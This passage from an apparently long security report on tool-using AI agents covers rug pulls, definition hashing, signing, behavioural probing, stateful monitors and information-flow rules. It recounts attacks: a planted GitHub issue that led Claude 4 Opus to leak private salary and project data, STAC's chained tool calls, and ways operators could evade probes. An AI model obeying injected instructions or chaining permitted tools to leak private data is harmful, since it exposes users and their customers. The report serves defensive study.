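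For the small team's `read_inbox` tool, the standard forms before and after the update might look like this:

```
{"description":"Returns recent messages","inputSchema":{"properties":{"count":{"type":"integer"}},"type":"object"},"name":"read_inbox"}

{"description":"Returns recent messages","inputSchema":{"properties":{"count":{"type":"integer"},"delete_after_reading":{"type":"boolean"}},"type":"object"},"name":"read_inbox"}
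```

The hashes differ, so the host withholds the tool. The hashes show only that something changed, but the host also kept the old text, so it can report to the team that `read_inbox` now has an option called `delete_after_reading`. The team can then refuse the new version or allow only calls that omit the option.

The host must withhold the new definition from the model as well as refuse calls to the tool, because a malicious description can mislead the model even if the tool is never called, as in the WhatsApp demonstration.

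Detection also depends on which fields the host hashes. The command-line program mcpseal hashes the name, description and input schema, and Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* defines a tool's fingerprint as a hash of its description and schema. Neither formula includes annotations. If a host hashed only those fields, an operator could relabel a destructive tool as read-only without changing the hash. A host like Codex CLI, which relies on annotations, might then stop asking the user to approve it.

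Hashing each tool separately is better than hashing the whole list. The company EDITED publishes one fingerprint for all the tools on its server, and its *Versioning & breaking changes* warns that the fingerprint can change because of a tool the user has no permission to call.

A definition hash misses changes made only to the code, like the one in postmark-mcp. It also can't show that the approved version was safe. assay-core's *PLAN — P56b Tool Definition Digest Binding (Q2 2026)* (2026) makes this point, describing the hash as a record of which definition someone reviewed.

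### Pinning a package version

For a local server, a user can pin the code by putting an exact version number in the configuration. Archestra's *Pin your MCP server versions* says that most introductory guides leave the number out, so the server can change between sessions without warning. Pinning postmark-mcp to version 1.0.15 would have kept the clean code in place when the malicious version 1.0.16 came out, but a user who first installed 1.0.16 and pinned it would have kept the malicious code.

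The official registry has rules meant to make version numbers reliable. According to *MCP Server Versioning and Backwards Compatibility* (2026), developers can't alter a version record after publishing it, must give an exact version instead of a range, and must assign a new number whenever they change a server's behaviour. A remote server's version number still doesn't guarantee which code is running, because the operator can replace the code without changing the number.

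Pinning a local package also leaves a gap, because most packages depend on others whose versions the pin doesn't fix. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, reinstalled four servers at the same versions and found that three tools then answered differently. The servers' software kit accepted a wide range of versions of one library, and the reinstall had picked a version with different error messages. This change was harmless, but a library update could also change what a tool does. To prevent this, the user needs a lock file that records the exact version of every dependency.

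### Signing a definition

With a digital signature, the operator of a server signs each definition with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the text came from the holder of the private key and that nobody has altered it since. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, proposed adding this to MCP. Under their Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, the signed definition also contains a version number and a list of the permissions the tool needs. The host then handles an incoming definition as follows:

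| What the host receives | What it does |
|---|---|
| An invalid signature | Rejects the tool without asking |
| A valid signature on a tool it has not seen before | Asks the user |
| A valid signature and a higher version number | Asks the user again |
| A valid signature and the approved version number, but different content | Records possible tampering and asks the user again |
| A valid signature and a lower version number | Logs a warning, then allows or blocks the tool according to its policy |

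If the mail server's operator signed the new `read_inbox` as version 1.1, the team would get an approval request, as with a plain hash. If an intruder broke into the server and added the option without the key, the host would reject the definition without asking the team to review it. Checking signatures can also reveal a change of owner if the new owner did not receive the old key.

A signature proves only who published a change. A dishonest operator can sign a harmful definition, or change the code and leave the signed definition alone. Bhatt and colleagues illustrate the rug pull with a wallpaper tool whose operator changes the code to also upload financial documents, while the tool is still labelled version 1.0. Their main remedy for hidden changes is to include a hash of the server's API contract, the formal description of the requests it accepts. The wallpaper tool could start uploading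 documents without any change to that contract, so the design would probably miss the paper's own example attack. Bhatt and colleagues published a prototype, but their security analysis relies on reasoning about the design and includes no tests against attacks.

Signing also takes more work than hashing. Operators have to guard their private keys, and hosts have to know which key belongs to whom. SchemaPin, an open-source project, lets developers publish their public keys on their own websites and has the client remember the first key it receives. The project claims that this protects users even if an attacker takes over the developer's infrastructure, but that is true only if the developer keeps the private key outside that infrastructure.

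### What the protocol and current products support

Tool definitions in the current Model Context Protocol specification have no field for a version, hash or signature. The July release tightened the checks that clients make when they log in to a server, but its announcement does not mention any way to verify tools.

A host can pin definitions without help from the protocol, since it receives the full text anyway. Signatures are different, because operators and hosts have to agree on a format. Several proposals exist:

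- SEP-1766 would require servers to publish a SHA-256 hash of every tool. It was still an open proposal on May 1, 2026, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), a design note from a project that already checks hashes in its own software.
- An Internet-Draft by Sharif covers signed definitions, pinning and the detection of rug pulls. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and it is not a standard.
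- Proposed guidance on tool versions would keep names stable across minor releases and require a new major version for changes that break existing calls.

SEP-1766 would help honest operators coordinate updates, but it adds little protection against a dishonest operator, who would supply both the tool and its hash. A host would still have to compute and store its own hash.

Some hosts have related checks, such as Cursor's on configuration files and Microsoft's screening of changed tools for Microsoft 365 Copilot.

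Users of other hosts can put a separate program between the host and its servers. One such program, mcpseal, starts each configured server, writes hashes of that server's tools to a lock file, and changes the host's configuration so that all calls pass through mcpseal's proxy. A team can keep the lock file with its code, so one person's review covers everyone. Microsoft's gateway specification also provides for comparing current tools with a stored baseline to detect additions, removals and modifications.

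### Testing a tool with known inputs

A host that can't read a tool's code has to call the tool to detect a change in the code. In ProbeID, Chen and colleagues' method, the host records a set of test calls and their answers while it still trusts the tool. A program generates the calls from the tool's schema, including calls with extreme values and calls with and without optional parameters. It removes details that naturally vary, such as timestamps, from the answers. Later the host repeats a random selection of the calls and measures how much the new answers differ from the old ones.

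Suppose a changed tool gives different answers on a fraction φ of inputs. The probability that m random test calls include at least one of those inputs is

1 − (1 − φ)^m

If φ is 0.3, one call has a 30% chance of detecting the change and eight calls have a 94% chance. Chen and colleagues tested this on a live tool that adds two numbers and a copy that was wrong on 30% of inputs. ProbeID identified the real tool in 27% of trials with one call and in 93% with eight.

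A single different answer may be normal variation, so ProbeID refuses a tool only if the average difference exceeds the tool's usual variation by more than a margin of

√(ln(2/δ) / 2m)

where δ is the error probability that the host accepts. In the simplest version, the difference is the share of test calls whose answers don't match. With δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.24 for 32 calls but 1.36 for one call. Since the share can't exceed 1, a tool with only one test call always passes.

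To see how real tools behave over time, Chen and colleagues selected 18 published servers, of which 16 ran without access keys. They recorded answers from 59 tools that only read data, then repeated the same calls eleven times over 77 days. The recorded server versions never changed, but seven tools drifted by more than their normal variation:

| Tools | What changed | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|
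| Three weather tools | Current conditions, forecast and air quality | New weather data |
| One tool that recommends AWS documentation | The difference from its first answers rose from 0.10 after a day to 1.00 after 55 days | The online service it queries, for reasons the researchers could not identify |
| Two file tools and one tool from a reference server | Error messages | The library version installed with the same server version |

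None of this is evidence of malice. Chen and colleagues applied a fixed rule to the last set of answers, using exact comparison and at most 32 test calls per tool. The rule rejected three of the seven drifted tools and accepted the other four, none of which could have failed, because three had only one test call each and the fourth had varied too much at the start. The rule also rejected a tool that had only timed out.

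Three out of seven is therefore not a detection rate for attacks, since refusing a weather tool because the weather has changed would be a false alarm. The sample is also less informative than its size suggests, because 18 of the 59 tools returned only errors.

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues tested deliberate changes by giving an agent 16 tasks that involved four servers and replacing those servers with copies that returned some wrong values. Without ProbeID, 93 of the 1,476 calls that the researchers could check returned wrong values, affecting 15 tasks. With ProbeID using up to 512 test calls per check, the figures fell to 20 of 1,159 calls and nine tasks, and ProbeID refused another 102 calls. It refused none when the servers were genuine. The benchmark rated every task as completed whether or not the values were wrong, so checking only for task completion would not have revealed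 the problem.

All the remaining wrong values came from two tools whose test calls never reached the altered behaviour. One did calculations on a table that the agent had created earlier. Its test calls asked about tables that didn't exist, so the real and altered versions gave the same error, and more calls of the same kind would not have helped.

The checks took about 500 test calls for each decision. Exact comparison with at most 32 calls protected about as many tasks and used 8,412 test calls in total instead of 126,428. But Chen and colleagues chose that setting after seeing earlier results, and it works better for tools that always give the same answer than for tools whose output varies.

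ProbeID can only detect changes that appear in the answers. The altered postmark-mcp package could have passed by returning the usual confirmation while it copied each message to the developer. A host also can't safely test `send_mail` or `delete_file` on live data, so it would need a test account or a copy of the server that it can reset.

To test `read_inbox`, the team would need a test mailbox, since a real inbox's contents change every day. The old test calls would miss the new `delete_after_reading` option because they don't use it, but a definition hash would detect it immediately. If the operator had instead kept the definition and made the tool delete every message it returned, the hash would stay the same, but a second test call would return no messages.

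An operator who can recognise test calls can defeat the method by answering them correctly and misbehaving on the rest. Random selection makes this harder. If an altered tool gives correct answers on 90% of inputs, 32 secretly chosen calls still have a 97% chance of exposing it (1 − 0.9^32). But the operator receives every test call and may learn the set over time, especially if the host sends the whole set at each check, as it did in the main agent experiment. A test account or an unusual pattern of requests could also reveal the test. Chen and colleagues don't claim protection against operators who adapt in this way, and the altered servers in their live tests did not distinguish test calls from real ones.

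### Which changes need fresh approval

Detection creates work, because most of the changes a host detects will be harmless. *Tool Metadata Poisoning* argues that people can't review the descriptions of hundreds of tools on every request. Hashing reduces the task to the tools that changed, but a large company may still have many of those. Bharti counted 38.7 changed descriptions a day among about 19,000 registry entries. If tool definitions changed at the same rate, a company with 100 servers would have about six to review each month. The real number is probably higher, since most servers have several tools. (For keeping audits of registry descriptions current, Bharti recommends a recheck whenever a hash changes, plus regular sweeps of the whole catalogue, over concentrating on the servers that changed most in the past.)

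A host could ask users to approve only changes that give a tool new parameters, permissions or destinations. Users would not have to review most rewordings, which would reduce approval fatigue somewhat. The table compares this narrower rule with asking about every change.

| Change | Ask about every change | Ask only about new parameters, permissions or destinations |
|---|---|---|
| A clearer description | Asks | Does not ask |
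| Hidden instructions in a description | Asks | Does not ask |
| A maximum price for a train search | Asks | Asks |
| `delete_after_reading` on `read_inbox` | Asks | Asks |
| A new permitted value, such as "delete", for an existing parameter | Asks | Asks only if the rule also covers new values |
| A new server address | Asks | Asks |
| New code behind the same definition and address | Does not ask | Does not ask |

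The narrower rule would let a changed description reach the model without anyone seeing it. This is a serious weakness, because the WhatsApp demonstration worked by changing a description. The rule also wouldn't remove all the harmless requests, since new search filters are common.

A rule based on compatibility would be even less suitable for security. MCProspero's *RFC 001* (2026), a software vendor's plan for handling outdated definitions, stops the agent only if a change breaks existing calls. If an update adds a parameter and old calls still work, the model mentions at a convenient moment that new features are available. That is sensible for keeping agents running, but it would treat the deletion option on `read_inbox` as a new feature and let the agent continue.

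A host could often avoid the choice by continuing to show the model the approved definition until somebody reviews the new one. If only the description had changed, the agent could keep working, and any instructions hidden in the new description would not reach the model. If the update added an optional parameter, the host could refuse calls that used it and allow the rest. This fails when the server stops accepting the old form of the call, or when a parameter keeps its name but changes its meaning. In those cases the host has to block the tool until somebody reviews the change.

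Waiting to approve an update can also reduce security, because some updates fix vulnerabilities. A team that pins a local server to an old version keeps that version's flaws, and somebody has to notice when a fix comes out. Microsoft's gateway specification includes a feed of known vulnerabilities in the software that servers depend on, which a team could use to decide which pins to update first. The operator of a remote server installs fixes for everyone at once, so withholding a changed tool doesn't leave the team on vulnerable code, but the agent can't use the tool until someone approves the change.

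## Harm from combinations of permitted actions

Even if pinning and testing keep every tool as the small team approved it, the agent can still do harm by using two approved tools one after the other.

### A private file in a public bug report

Suppose a customer complains that the team's software can't import a file, and a team member asks the agent to investigate and report the bug. The agent opens the file with `read_file`, finds the lines that cause the error and posts a report with `create_issue`. To help whoever fixes the bug, it quotes those lines, which contain the names and bank details of the customer's clients. The project is public, so anyone can now read them.

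The host forwarded both calls because neither tool was on the denylist, which was still complete. Neither call was harmful by itself. The harm came from text that the agent got from the first call and put into the second.

An attacker could cause the same two calls by planting an instruction in an issue that the agent reads while it looks for duplicates.

### Why a check on single calls can't stop the leak

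A check is memoryless if its result depends only on the current call's tool name and arguments. Denylists and allowlists are both memoryless, even when they use wildcards or argument patterns.

Let c(a) be 1 if a memoryless check lets call a run, and 0 if it refuses. The host runs a whole sequence of calls a₁, a₂, …, aₙ only if

c(a₁) × c(a₂) × … × c(aₙ) = 1

If the check c permits every call in the sequence, the product is 1, whatever the calls do together. A check that permits both reading the file and posting the report therefore permits the leak. To stop the leak, the team has to set one of the two factors to 0. Because c doesn't take earlier calls into account, that factor is then 0 in every session, including those in which the call would have been harmless. The product also doesn't depend on the order of the calls, although posting a report before reading the file doesn't reveal the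 file's contents.

If the rules match only tool names, the team must therefore give up `read_file` or `create_issue`, or accept the leak. If the rules can also check arguments, the team could block `read_file` only for the folder with customers' files, which works if all the confidential files are there and the agent never needs them. It could also block reports that contain anything resembling an account number. That would have caught the bank details, but it would miss a paragraph from a contract and might miss details that the agent had reworded.

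In some cases, no rule that checks only a call's arguments can give the right answer. For example, a team member might dictate a sentence about a customer's failed import and want it published, while in another session the agent takes the same sentence from a confidential complaint. The two `create_issue` calls are identical, so a check with no memory of earlier steps must allow both or block both, and it will be wrong in one of the sessions.

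A person who approves calls can remember earlier ones, so the proof doesn't apply to them. Someone who has just watched the agent open a customer's file may recognise the text in the report, so asking for approval of `create_issue` offers some protection that a fixed rule can't. This depends on the person reading the prompt and knowing where the text came from. The proof also doesn't cover a classifier that receives the earlier calls, like the one in Claude Code's auto mode, though the classifier can make mistakes.

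### What a monitor with memory can enforce

In computer security, a monitor watches a program's steps and intervenes before a forbidden one. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) worked out which policies a monitor can enforce. His monitors stop the program, but he notes that replacing the forbidden step with an acceptable one makes no material difference. The result therefore also applies to a host that refuses a tool call and lets the agent continue.

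Schneider proved that monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are policies requiring that some bad thing never happens. Whether a run of the program satisfies such a policy must depend on that run alone. If the beginning of a run breaks the policy, nothing that happens later can make the run acceptable. Every violation must also show up after a finite number of steps.

"The agent never calls `delete_file`" is a safety property. So is a policy that forbids sending messages after reading a file, which Schneider uses as his first example. The monitor for it needs two states:

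| State | File read | Message sent | Any other step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No file read yet (start) | Allow, and move to "file read" | Allow | Allow |
| File read | Allow | Refuse | Allow |

A denylist is a monitor with a single state, because the agent's earlier calls don't affect whether the host allows the next one. Adding a second state, which takes one bit of memory to record whether the agent has read a file, is enough to stop the leak. If the host blocked messages after a file read, and counted `read_file` as reading a file and `create_issue` as sending a message, it would have refused the bug report with the bank details. The team could keep both tools, and the agent could still post reports in sessions where it hadn't read a file.

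This rule also refuses many harmless reports. An agent that has read the public installation guide couldn't report a spelling mistake in it. The team would rather refuse only reports that reveal something private, but Schneider showed that no monitor can enforce exactly that policy, because it isn't a safety property. Whether a report reveals anything about a file depends on what the agent would have written if the file had been different, and a monitor can observe only the run that took place. Suppose the agent reads a contract and then posts a request for the software to support euros. The request reveals something about the contract if the agent posted it because the contract mentioned a new German customer, but not if the agent would have posted it whatever the contract contained.

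A monitor that reliably prevents leaks must therefore enforce a stricter policy and refuse some harmless calls. How many depends on the rule. For example, a monitor that tracks which data came from private files refuses fewer of them than one that treats every file as private.

The team could add such a rule without replacing its denylist. Schneider found that several monitors running together enforce all their policies.

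### Brewer and Nash's wall between clients

Financial firms had a rule of this kind before there was a general theory of monitors. An analyst who advises one company must not use inside knowledge about its competitors. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) turned this rule into a mathematical model for computer systems.

The model groups files by company, and companies by the markets in which they compete. In Brewer and Nash's example, the system holds data on one bank and two oil companies. A new analyst may open any company's files. Once she opens one oil company's files, the system refuses her the other's, but she can still open the bank's because it doesn't compete with either oil company. To apply the rule, the system has to record who has opened what, so it keeps a table with a row for each person and a column for each file.

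Brewer and Nash compared this with the Bell-LaPadula model, a military scheme in which labels on people and documents determine who may read what. Suppose an analyst falls ill and a manager wants a colleague to take over her client. Whether that is allowed depends on which files the colleague has already opened, which the labels don't record. A list of permitted tools likewise doesn't record what an agent has already done.

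Policies based on past access are among those that a monitor can enforce, as Basin et al. (2012) point out. The team could treat its private files and its public tracker like two competing companies, so that each session may use one or the other. An agent would then need two sessions for a task that involves both, with a person carrying over whatever is safe to publish. (The model had a similar cost for firms, which need at least as many analysts as there are competing clients in their largest market.)

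Remembering what each person has read isn't enough, however. Brewer and Nash describe one analyst who copies oil company A's data into the bank's files, where a second analyst, who works for oil company B, can read it. They therefore added a rule that nobody may write to one company's files while able to read another company's confidential data. Separate agent sessions have the same weakness. If the team blocked public posts only in sessions that had read from a confidential folder, and had also allowed `replace_file`, one session could save part of a contract in an ordinary folder and a later session could publish it without either session breaking the rule.

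### Counting the combinations

The team can write a rule about a combination only after somebody notices that it is dangerous. With n permitted tools, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples to consider. Each added tool forms a new pair with every existing tool and a new triple with every existing pair.

| Permitted tools | Pairs | Triples | Pairs added by one more tool | Triples added by one more tool |
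|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 19,600 | 50 | 1,225 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | 100 | 4,950 |

The small team can review its ten pairs in an afternoon. At two minutes each, the 1,225 pairs for 50 tools would take about 41 hours, and the triples would take more than 650. These figures don't account for the order of the calls, which matters for a leak, or for sequences that use the same tool twice.

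Adding a tool means reviewing all the existing ones again, even if the new tool is safe by itself. For example, a server might add `fetch_page`, which returns the text of a web page and changes nothing. A reviewer who considers it alone would probably approve it. But requesting a page sends its address to the site, and an agent that has read a private file can put part of the file's contents in that address. The reviewer would notice this only by considering `fetch_page` together with `read_file`.

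Changing a tool has nearly the same effect as adding one, since each tool in a set of 50 belongs to 49 pairs and 1,176 triples. *Stealth Apart, Harm Together* (2026) describes an attack that exploits this by making small edits to several components that are harmless until the edited components run together. A team that reviewed the edits one at a time could approve them all. There is no general theoretical shortcut for checking combinations either. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists proving that secure components stay secure together as an open problem.

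A team can reduce the work by labelling each tool with what it can do, such as reading files or contacting the network, and having a program check for dangerous combinations of labels. A new tool then needs only one human review. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on ClawHub, a public registry of skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that give an agent new abilities. The test used eight labels and ten forbidden combinations, such as combining reading files with sending data over the network.

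Wang and colleagues collected 1,520 skills, of which 651 contained no forbidden combination by themselves. Those 651 form 211,575 pairs, and the program flagged 47,075 of them (22%). Most of these were false alarms. The program assigned labels by searching for fixed text patterns, so even a passing mention of a file could count as the ability to read one. Two language models marked 200 of the flagged combinations, and a person then checked them. After weighting, about 18% were real risks (95% confidence interval 11 to 27%). Wang and colleagues estimate that roughly 4% of all pairs, or about 8,600, are risky, assuming that the different warnings for one pair are equally reliable.

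Most pairs are probably harmless, but a reviewer who looks at skills one at a time will miss thousands of risky pairs among the 651 skills. If 4% of pairs are risky, even a user with only ten randomly chosen skills has 45 pairs and can expect about two risky ones.

### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison proposed a much shorter test. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against giving an agent three things at the same time:

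- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out

An attacker needs all three to steal data by prompt injection. The untrusted content carries the instruction to the model, the private data is what the attacker wants, and the external channel delivers it. In the small team's configuration, the five permitted tools cover all three:

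| Tool | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| `list_files` | Yes | No | No |
| `read_file` | Yes | If the file came from outside | No |
| `read_inbox` | Yes | Yes | No |
| `list_issues` | No | Yes | No |
| `create_issue` | No | No | Yes |

The deny rule on `send_mail` still let the agent send data out through `create_issue`. Blocking `create_issue` as well would break the trifecta with the fewest lost tools, since the team would give up only one more. Blocking access to the private data instead would take three deny rules and leave the agent with little to do.

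The ways an agent can send data to an outsider are easy to overlook. Willison considers them almost limitless, because any tool that can make a web request, load an image or show the user a link can do it. He argues that MCP makes the problem worse by encouraging people to mix tools from different sources. The vendor of a finished product can block these routes, and he reports that vendors usually did so promptly when researchers found such an attack, but no vendor is responsible for a combination of tools that the user put together.

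Willison distrusts products that claim to detect 95% of these attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security. An attacker can keep trying, and if each attempt independently has a 5% chance of getting past the filter, at least one of 14 attempts will more likely than not succeed. He advises users to avoid the combination. This advice is sound but restrictive. An assistant that handles email has private data and untrusted content from the start, so under it the assistant could never send anything.

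The trifecta concerns theft by an outsider and doesn't cover every harmful combination. An agent can accidentally leak a file without reading untrusted content, and it can destroy data without sending anything out.

### The salary in the pull request

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated the trifecta with a single server, the official one for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The researchers set up an account with a public repository for a Pac-Man game and several private repositories. Anyone could post issues on the public repository, and the researchers posted an issue containing hidden instructions for an agent.

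They then connected the Claude Desktop application, running the Claude 4 Opus model, to the server and asked it to look at the open issues. When the agent reached the planted issue, it followed the instructions by reading data from the private repositories and putting it in a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public repository. The pull request revealed the names of private projects, the account owner's plan to move to South America and his salary.

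No tool had changed, and each one worked as described. Invariant Labs therefore concluded that GitHub alone couldn't fix the problem by correcting the server's code. A denylist could have stopped this attack only by blocking a tool the user needed for ordinary work, such as the one that opens pull requests.

Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each call by default, so the user would have had a good opportunity to notice something wrong when confirming the pull request. But Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

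The company's remedy is much like Brewer and Nash's wall. It published a rule that lets an agent work with only one repository per session. The agent may start with any of them, but once it has read the public repository's issues, it can't access the private ones. This would have stopped the attack without having to recognise malicious text. But it also stops a programmer from using the agent to compare two repositories.

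Invariant Labs gives no success rate for this attack or its WhatsApp demonstration, and it sells software to prevent such attacks. The model dates from May 2025, and newer ones may be harder to deceive. In a small part of their study, Wang and colleagues gave three Claude models descriptions of risky skill pairs along with injected instructions, and none made a forbidden call in 27 trials. With so few trials, a true rate of up to about 11% is still plausible, and the cheap models that Yao and colleagues tested in 2026 often obeyed injected instructions.

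### An API key that nobody meant to publish

Better resistance to attackers wouldn't prevent every leak, because an agent can combine tools harmfully while doing what its user asked. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a case from their work at Brown University. A user asks an agent to start a new project by copying a configuration file from an old one, and later to publish the whole project on GitHub. The file contains a private API key (a password that programs use to access a service), which the agent publishes with everything else.

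Adam and colleagues saw this happen with Claude 4.5 Haiku, though they don't say how often. Both requests were reasonable, and the user may have forgotten that the key was in the file. An approval prompt might not have helped, because a command that publishes a project doesn't show what is in the project's files. A rule that searches a call's arguments for passwords could miss the leak for the same reason.

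They argue that fixed rules for all situations can prevent this only through blanket restrictions, such as cutting the agent off from the network, which users would soon disable. The two-state rule from Schneider's example, which forbids sending anything after reading a file, would be one of these restrictions. It would block almost every publication of a project, because publishing nearly always follows reading or writing the project's files.

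*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a hypothetical agent resolves conflicts in its user's calendar. It has tools to list events, change them and send emails. The user adds a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails a colleague about the change, mentioning the treatment as the reason. The example shows that the calls an agent needs for its job can cause harm in combination. If the host blocked all emails after the agent had listed the user's events, the agent could not tell colleagues by email that a meeting had moved.

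Engineers call this kind of problem a feature interaction. Complex systems often fail when features that are safe separately conflict, even though no component is faulty, so Doshi and colleagues apply the idea to agents.

### STAC's chains of innocent calls

The largest of these experiments tested whether models notice when a series of requests adds up to something harmful. In *STAC*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) built 483 attacks, each a chain of two to six tool calls. In their opening example, a user asks an agent to compress an important document, then to delete the original because a copy exists, and finally to free up disk space by deleting all compressed files, which destroys the only remaining copy.

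The attacker here is the user, or someone who has taken over the user's account, so these attacks don't involve prompt injection. Language models built and judged each attack in five steps:

1. One model planned a chain in which every call except the last looked harmless.
2. Another ran the calls in a simulated environment and revised any that failed.
3. A third wrote ordinary-sounding user messages that would lead to each call before the last. Together with the calls and their results, these became the history of a conversation.
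4. A fourth continued from that history and had up to three messages to persuade the agent under test to make the final call.
5. A judge scored whether the agent had fully reached the harmful goal.

The agent under test therefore received a record showing that it had made the earlier calls, although it had not. Li and colleagues argue that an attacker with access to an account could forge such a record. This is possible in some systems, but it is an additional requirement for the attack.

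The tests covered eight models, including GPT-4.1, two Llama models and three from Mistral. After three messages, the attacks had succeeded in 91.2% of cases on average, ranging from 77.8% for Magistral Small to 95.0% for GPT-4.1 mini. Magistral Small seldom refused, and its rate was lower because it was less able to carry out the requests. Across all eight models, agents clearly refused in only about 1% of cases by the end.

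These figures have several weaknesses. GPT-4.1 filled every role except writing the messages for the history, so the same model planned the attacks, carried them out and judged whether they had worked. Li and colleagues leave checks by people and other models to later work. None of the eight tested models is newer than June 2025.

The chain itself also contributed less than the headline suggests, because these models would usually have made the final call without it. On 390 of the cases, Li and colleagues compared the full attack with a single message that asked for the same final result without any history. The single message succeeded in 72.8% of them and the full attack in 95.1%.

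That matters for denylists because some of the final calls were probably harmful on their own. Deleting all compressed files could destroy valuable data even in a fresh session, so a complete denylist would block it. The small team's rule on `delete_file` would have stopped the example earlier, when the agent tried to delete the original. Li and colleagues don't report how many of their chains a complete denylist would have let through.

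The attacks worked less often on real MCP servers. The full method had a 35.5% success rate on 32 tasks with GPT-4.1, using a file server and a browser server and an attacker who knew only the tool definitions. An attacker who improvised without prepared chains had a 12.5% success rate. Li and colleagues regard the results on real servers as closer to what an outsider could achieve, and the 95.1% as an upper limit for someone who can see all the tools and data.

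### Asking the model to watch the whole conversation

Li and colleagues also tested five defences, all of which add text to the model's standing instructions. The table shows how often the attacks on GPT-4.1 still succeeded.

| Added instructions | After one message | After three messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 93.4% |
| Treat specially marked user text as separate from the system's instructions | 85.3% | 92.5% |
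| Avoid ten common kinds of failure | 85.1% | 93.2% |
| Summarise what the user has been trying to do overall | 79.3% | 87.0% |
| Weigh the harms and benefits before each call | 58.6% | 86.7% |
| Follow safety guidelines drawn from earlier attacks (ToolShield) | 68.5% | 78.1% |

Weighing harms and benefits helped most at first, but two further messages from the attacker removed most of the gain. ToolShield's protection lasted better, perhaps because it had learned from attacks in the same environments, an advantage that a team facing a new attack wouldn't have. On three other models, at least 74% of attacks succeeded by the third message with every defence tested.

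An attacker that knew the exact wording of a defence did 7 to 10 percentage points worse after three messages than one that didn't. It tried to argue its way around the instructions, which gave the model more signs of an attack and lost the natural flow of conversation that had made the original attack work.

Li and colleagues take the results as evidence that reasoning about the whole sequence isn't enough. That holds for these models reasoning about their own conversations, but the experiment included no monitor outside the model, such as one that searches a log of calls or compares the data before and after. Persuasive messages have no effect on a two-state rule, so little can be inferred from the results about how well such a rule would work.

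### How often harmful combinations occur in use

The 91.2% is the share of attempted attacks that succeed in STAC, under conditions that favour the attacker. The share of everyday sessions in which such an attack does harm also depends on how often someone attempts one, which STAC does not measure. If someone attacked one session in 10,000 this way, a 91.2% success rate would mean harm in about 9 sessions out of 100,000. If someone attacked one in 100, it would mean harm in about 9 out of 1,000.

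It also can't show what share of all tool combinations is dangerous, because its combinations were built to be dangerous and a model repaired the chains that didn't run. It doesn't cover accidents either, such as the published API key, where nobody is trying to cause harm.

A team deciding whether to block a sequence of actions also needs to know how often people use it harmlessly, which a benchmark containing only attacks can't measure. For example, compressing a file and then deleting the original is routine. If 1,000 users do this for every one who means harm, a rule against it would refuse 1,000 harmless requests for each attack it stops.

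The ClawHub study comes a little closer to ordinary use, because it started from skills that people had published for ordinary purposes. But it counted the risky pairs that those skills make possible, and an agent may never use both skills in a pair together. In one test, Wang and colleagues directly asked six models to download and run a program, and varied only which skills were installed. The models complied in 11 of 18 trials with a risky pair, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair, and 17 of 18 with no skills. For a request this explicit, the choice of model mattered more than the combination of skills. Neither study recorded ordinary sessions to see how often an agent caused damage by combining two harmless calls without being asked.

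## Rules that follow data across several actions

The host let the agent publish the customer's bank details because it checked each call separately. The simplest remedy is for the host to record the calls in a session and refuse certain sequences.

### A list of forbidden combinations

Three of the small team's permitted tools return private data (`list_files`, `read_file` and `read_inbox`), and one, `create_issue`, publishes text. The team could write three rules, each forbidding `create_issue` after one of those three tools has been used. An agent that had opened the customer's file could not then post the report.

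A list of forbidden sequences is still a denylist, and it becomes outdated in the same way as a list of single calls. Suppose a server adds `fetch_page`, which can send private text out in a web address. No rule mentions it, so the team needs three more, one for each tool that returns private data. If the files server then adds `search_files`, which returns matching passages, the team needs another two, one for each tool that can send data out. With s tools that return private data and k tools that send data out, the list needs s × k entries. With ten of each, that is 100 entries, and each new tool of either kind leaves the list ten entries short.

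If the team labels its tools by what they can do, as in the ClawHub study, a single rule replaces the whole list. The rule forbids an agent from using a tool that can send data out after it has used one that reads private data. Someone still has to label each new tool.

### Two capabilities out of three

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies this idea to whole sessions. It builds on Willison's lethal trifecta and says that an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

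- it can process untrustworthy input
- it can access sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate externally

The last property is broader than its counterpart in the trifecta because it also includes changes such as deleting a file. If a task requires all three properties, the agent needs human supervision or another reliable check.

Meta illustrates the cost with an assistant that manages a user's email:

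| Property removed | How the assistant works | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | It reads messages only from trusted senders | Help with messages from strangers |
| Private data | It runs in a test environment without the real mailbox | Nearly everything an email assistant is for |
| Free communication | It sends messages only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Replies to new contacts without an interruption |

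An agent can sometimes change its properties during a session. In another of Meta's examples, an agent searches the web without access to private data, then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. This works for research that ends in an internal memo, but not for a task that ends in a public post.

The small team's support request needs all three properties. The file came from a customer, so it is private and untrustworthy, and the report is public. The rule would require a person to approve the report. Meta concedes that people may confirm such requests blindly, and that approval doesn't suit agents that run in the background.

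The rule also permits some leaks. The agent that published an API key in the Brown University example needed only two of the properties, access to the user's own files and a way to publish them. Meta says the rule doesn't protect against an agent's mistakes. It supports the rule with hypothetical agents rather than measurements, but the logic is sound for the attacks the rule covers, since an attacker who can't complete the attack chain can't steal the data.

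### How a label follows a file

Information-flow control is more precise because it labels the data as well as the tools. For the customer's file, it would work like this:

1. The agent calls `read_file`, and the host labels the returned text "private".
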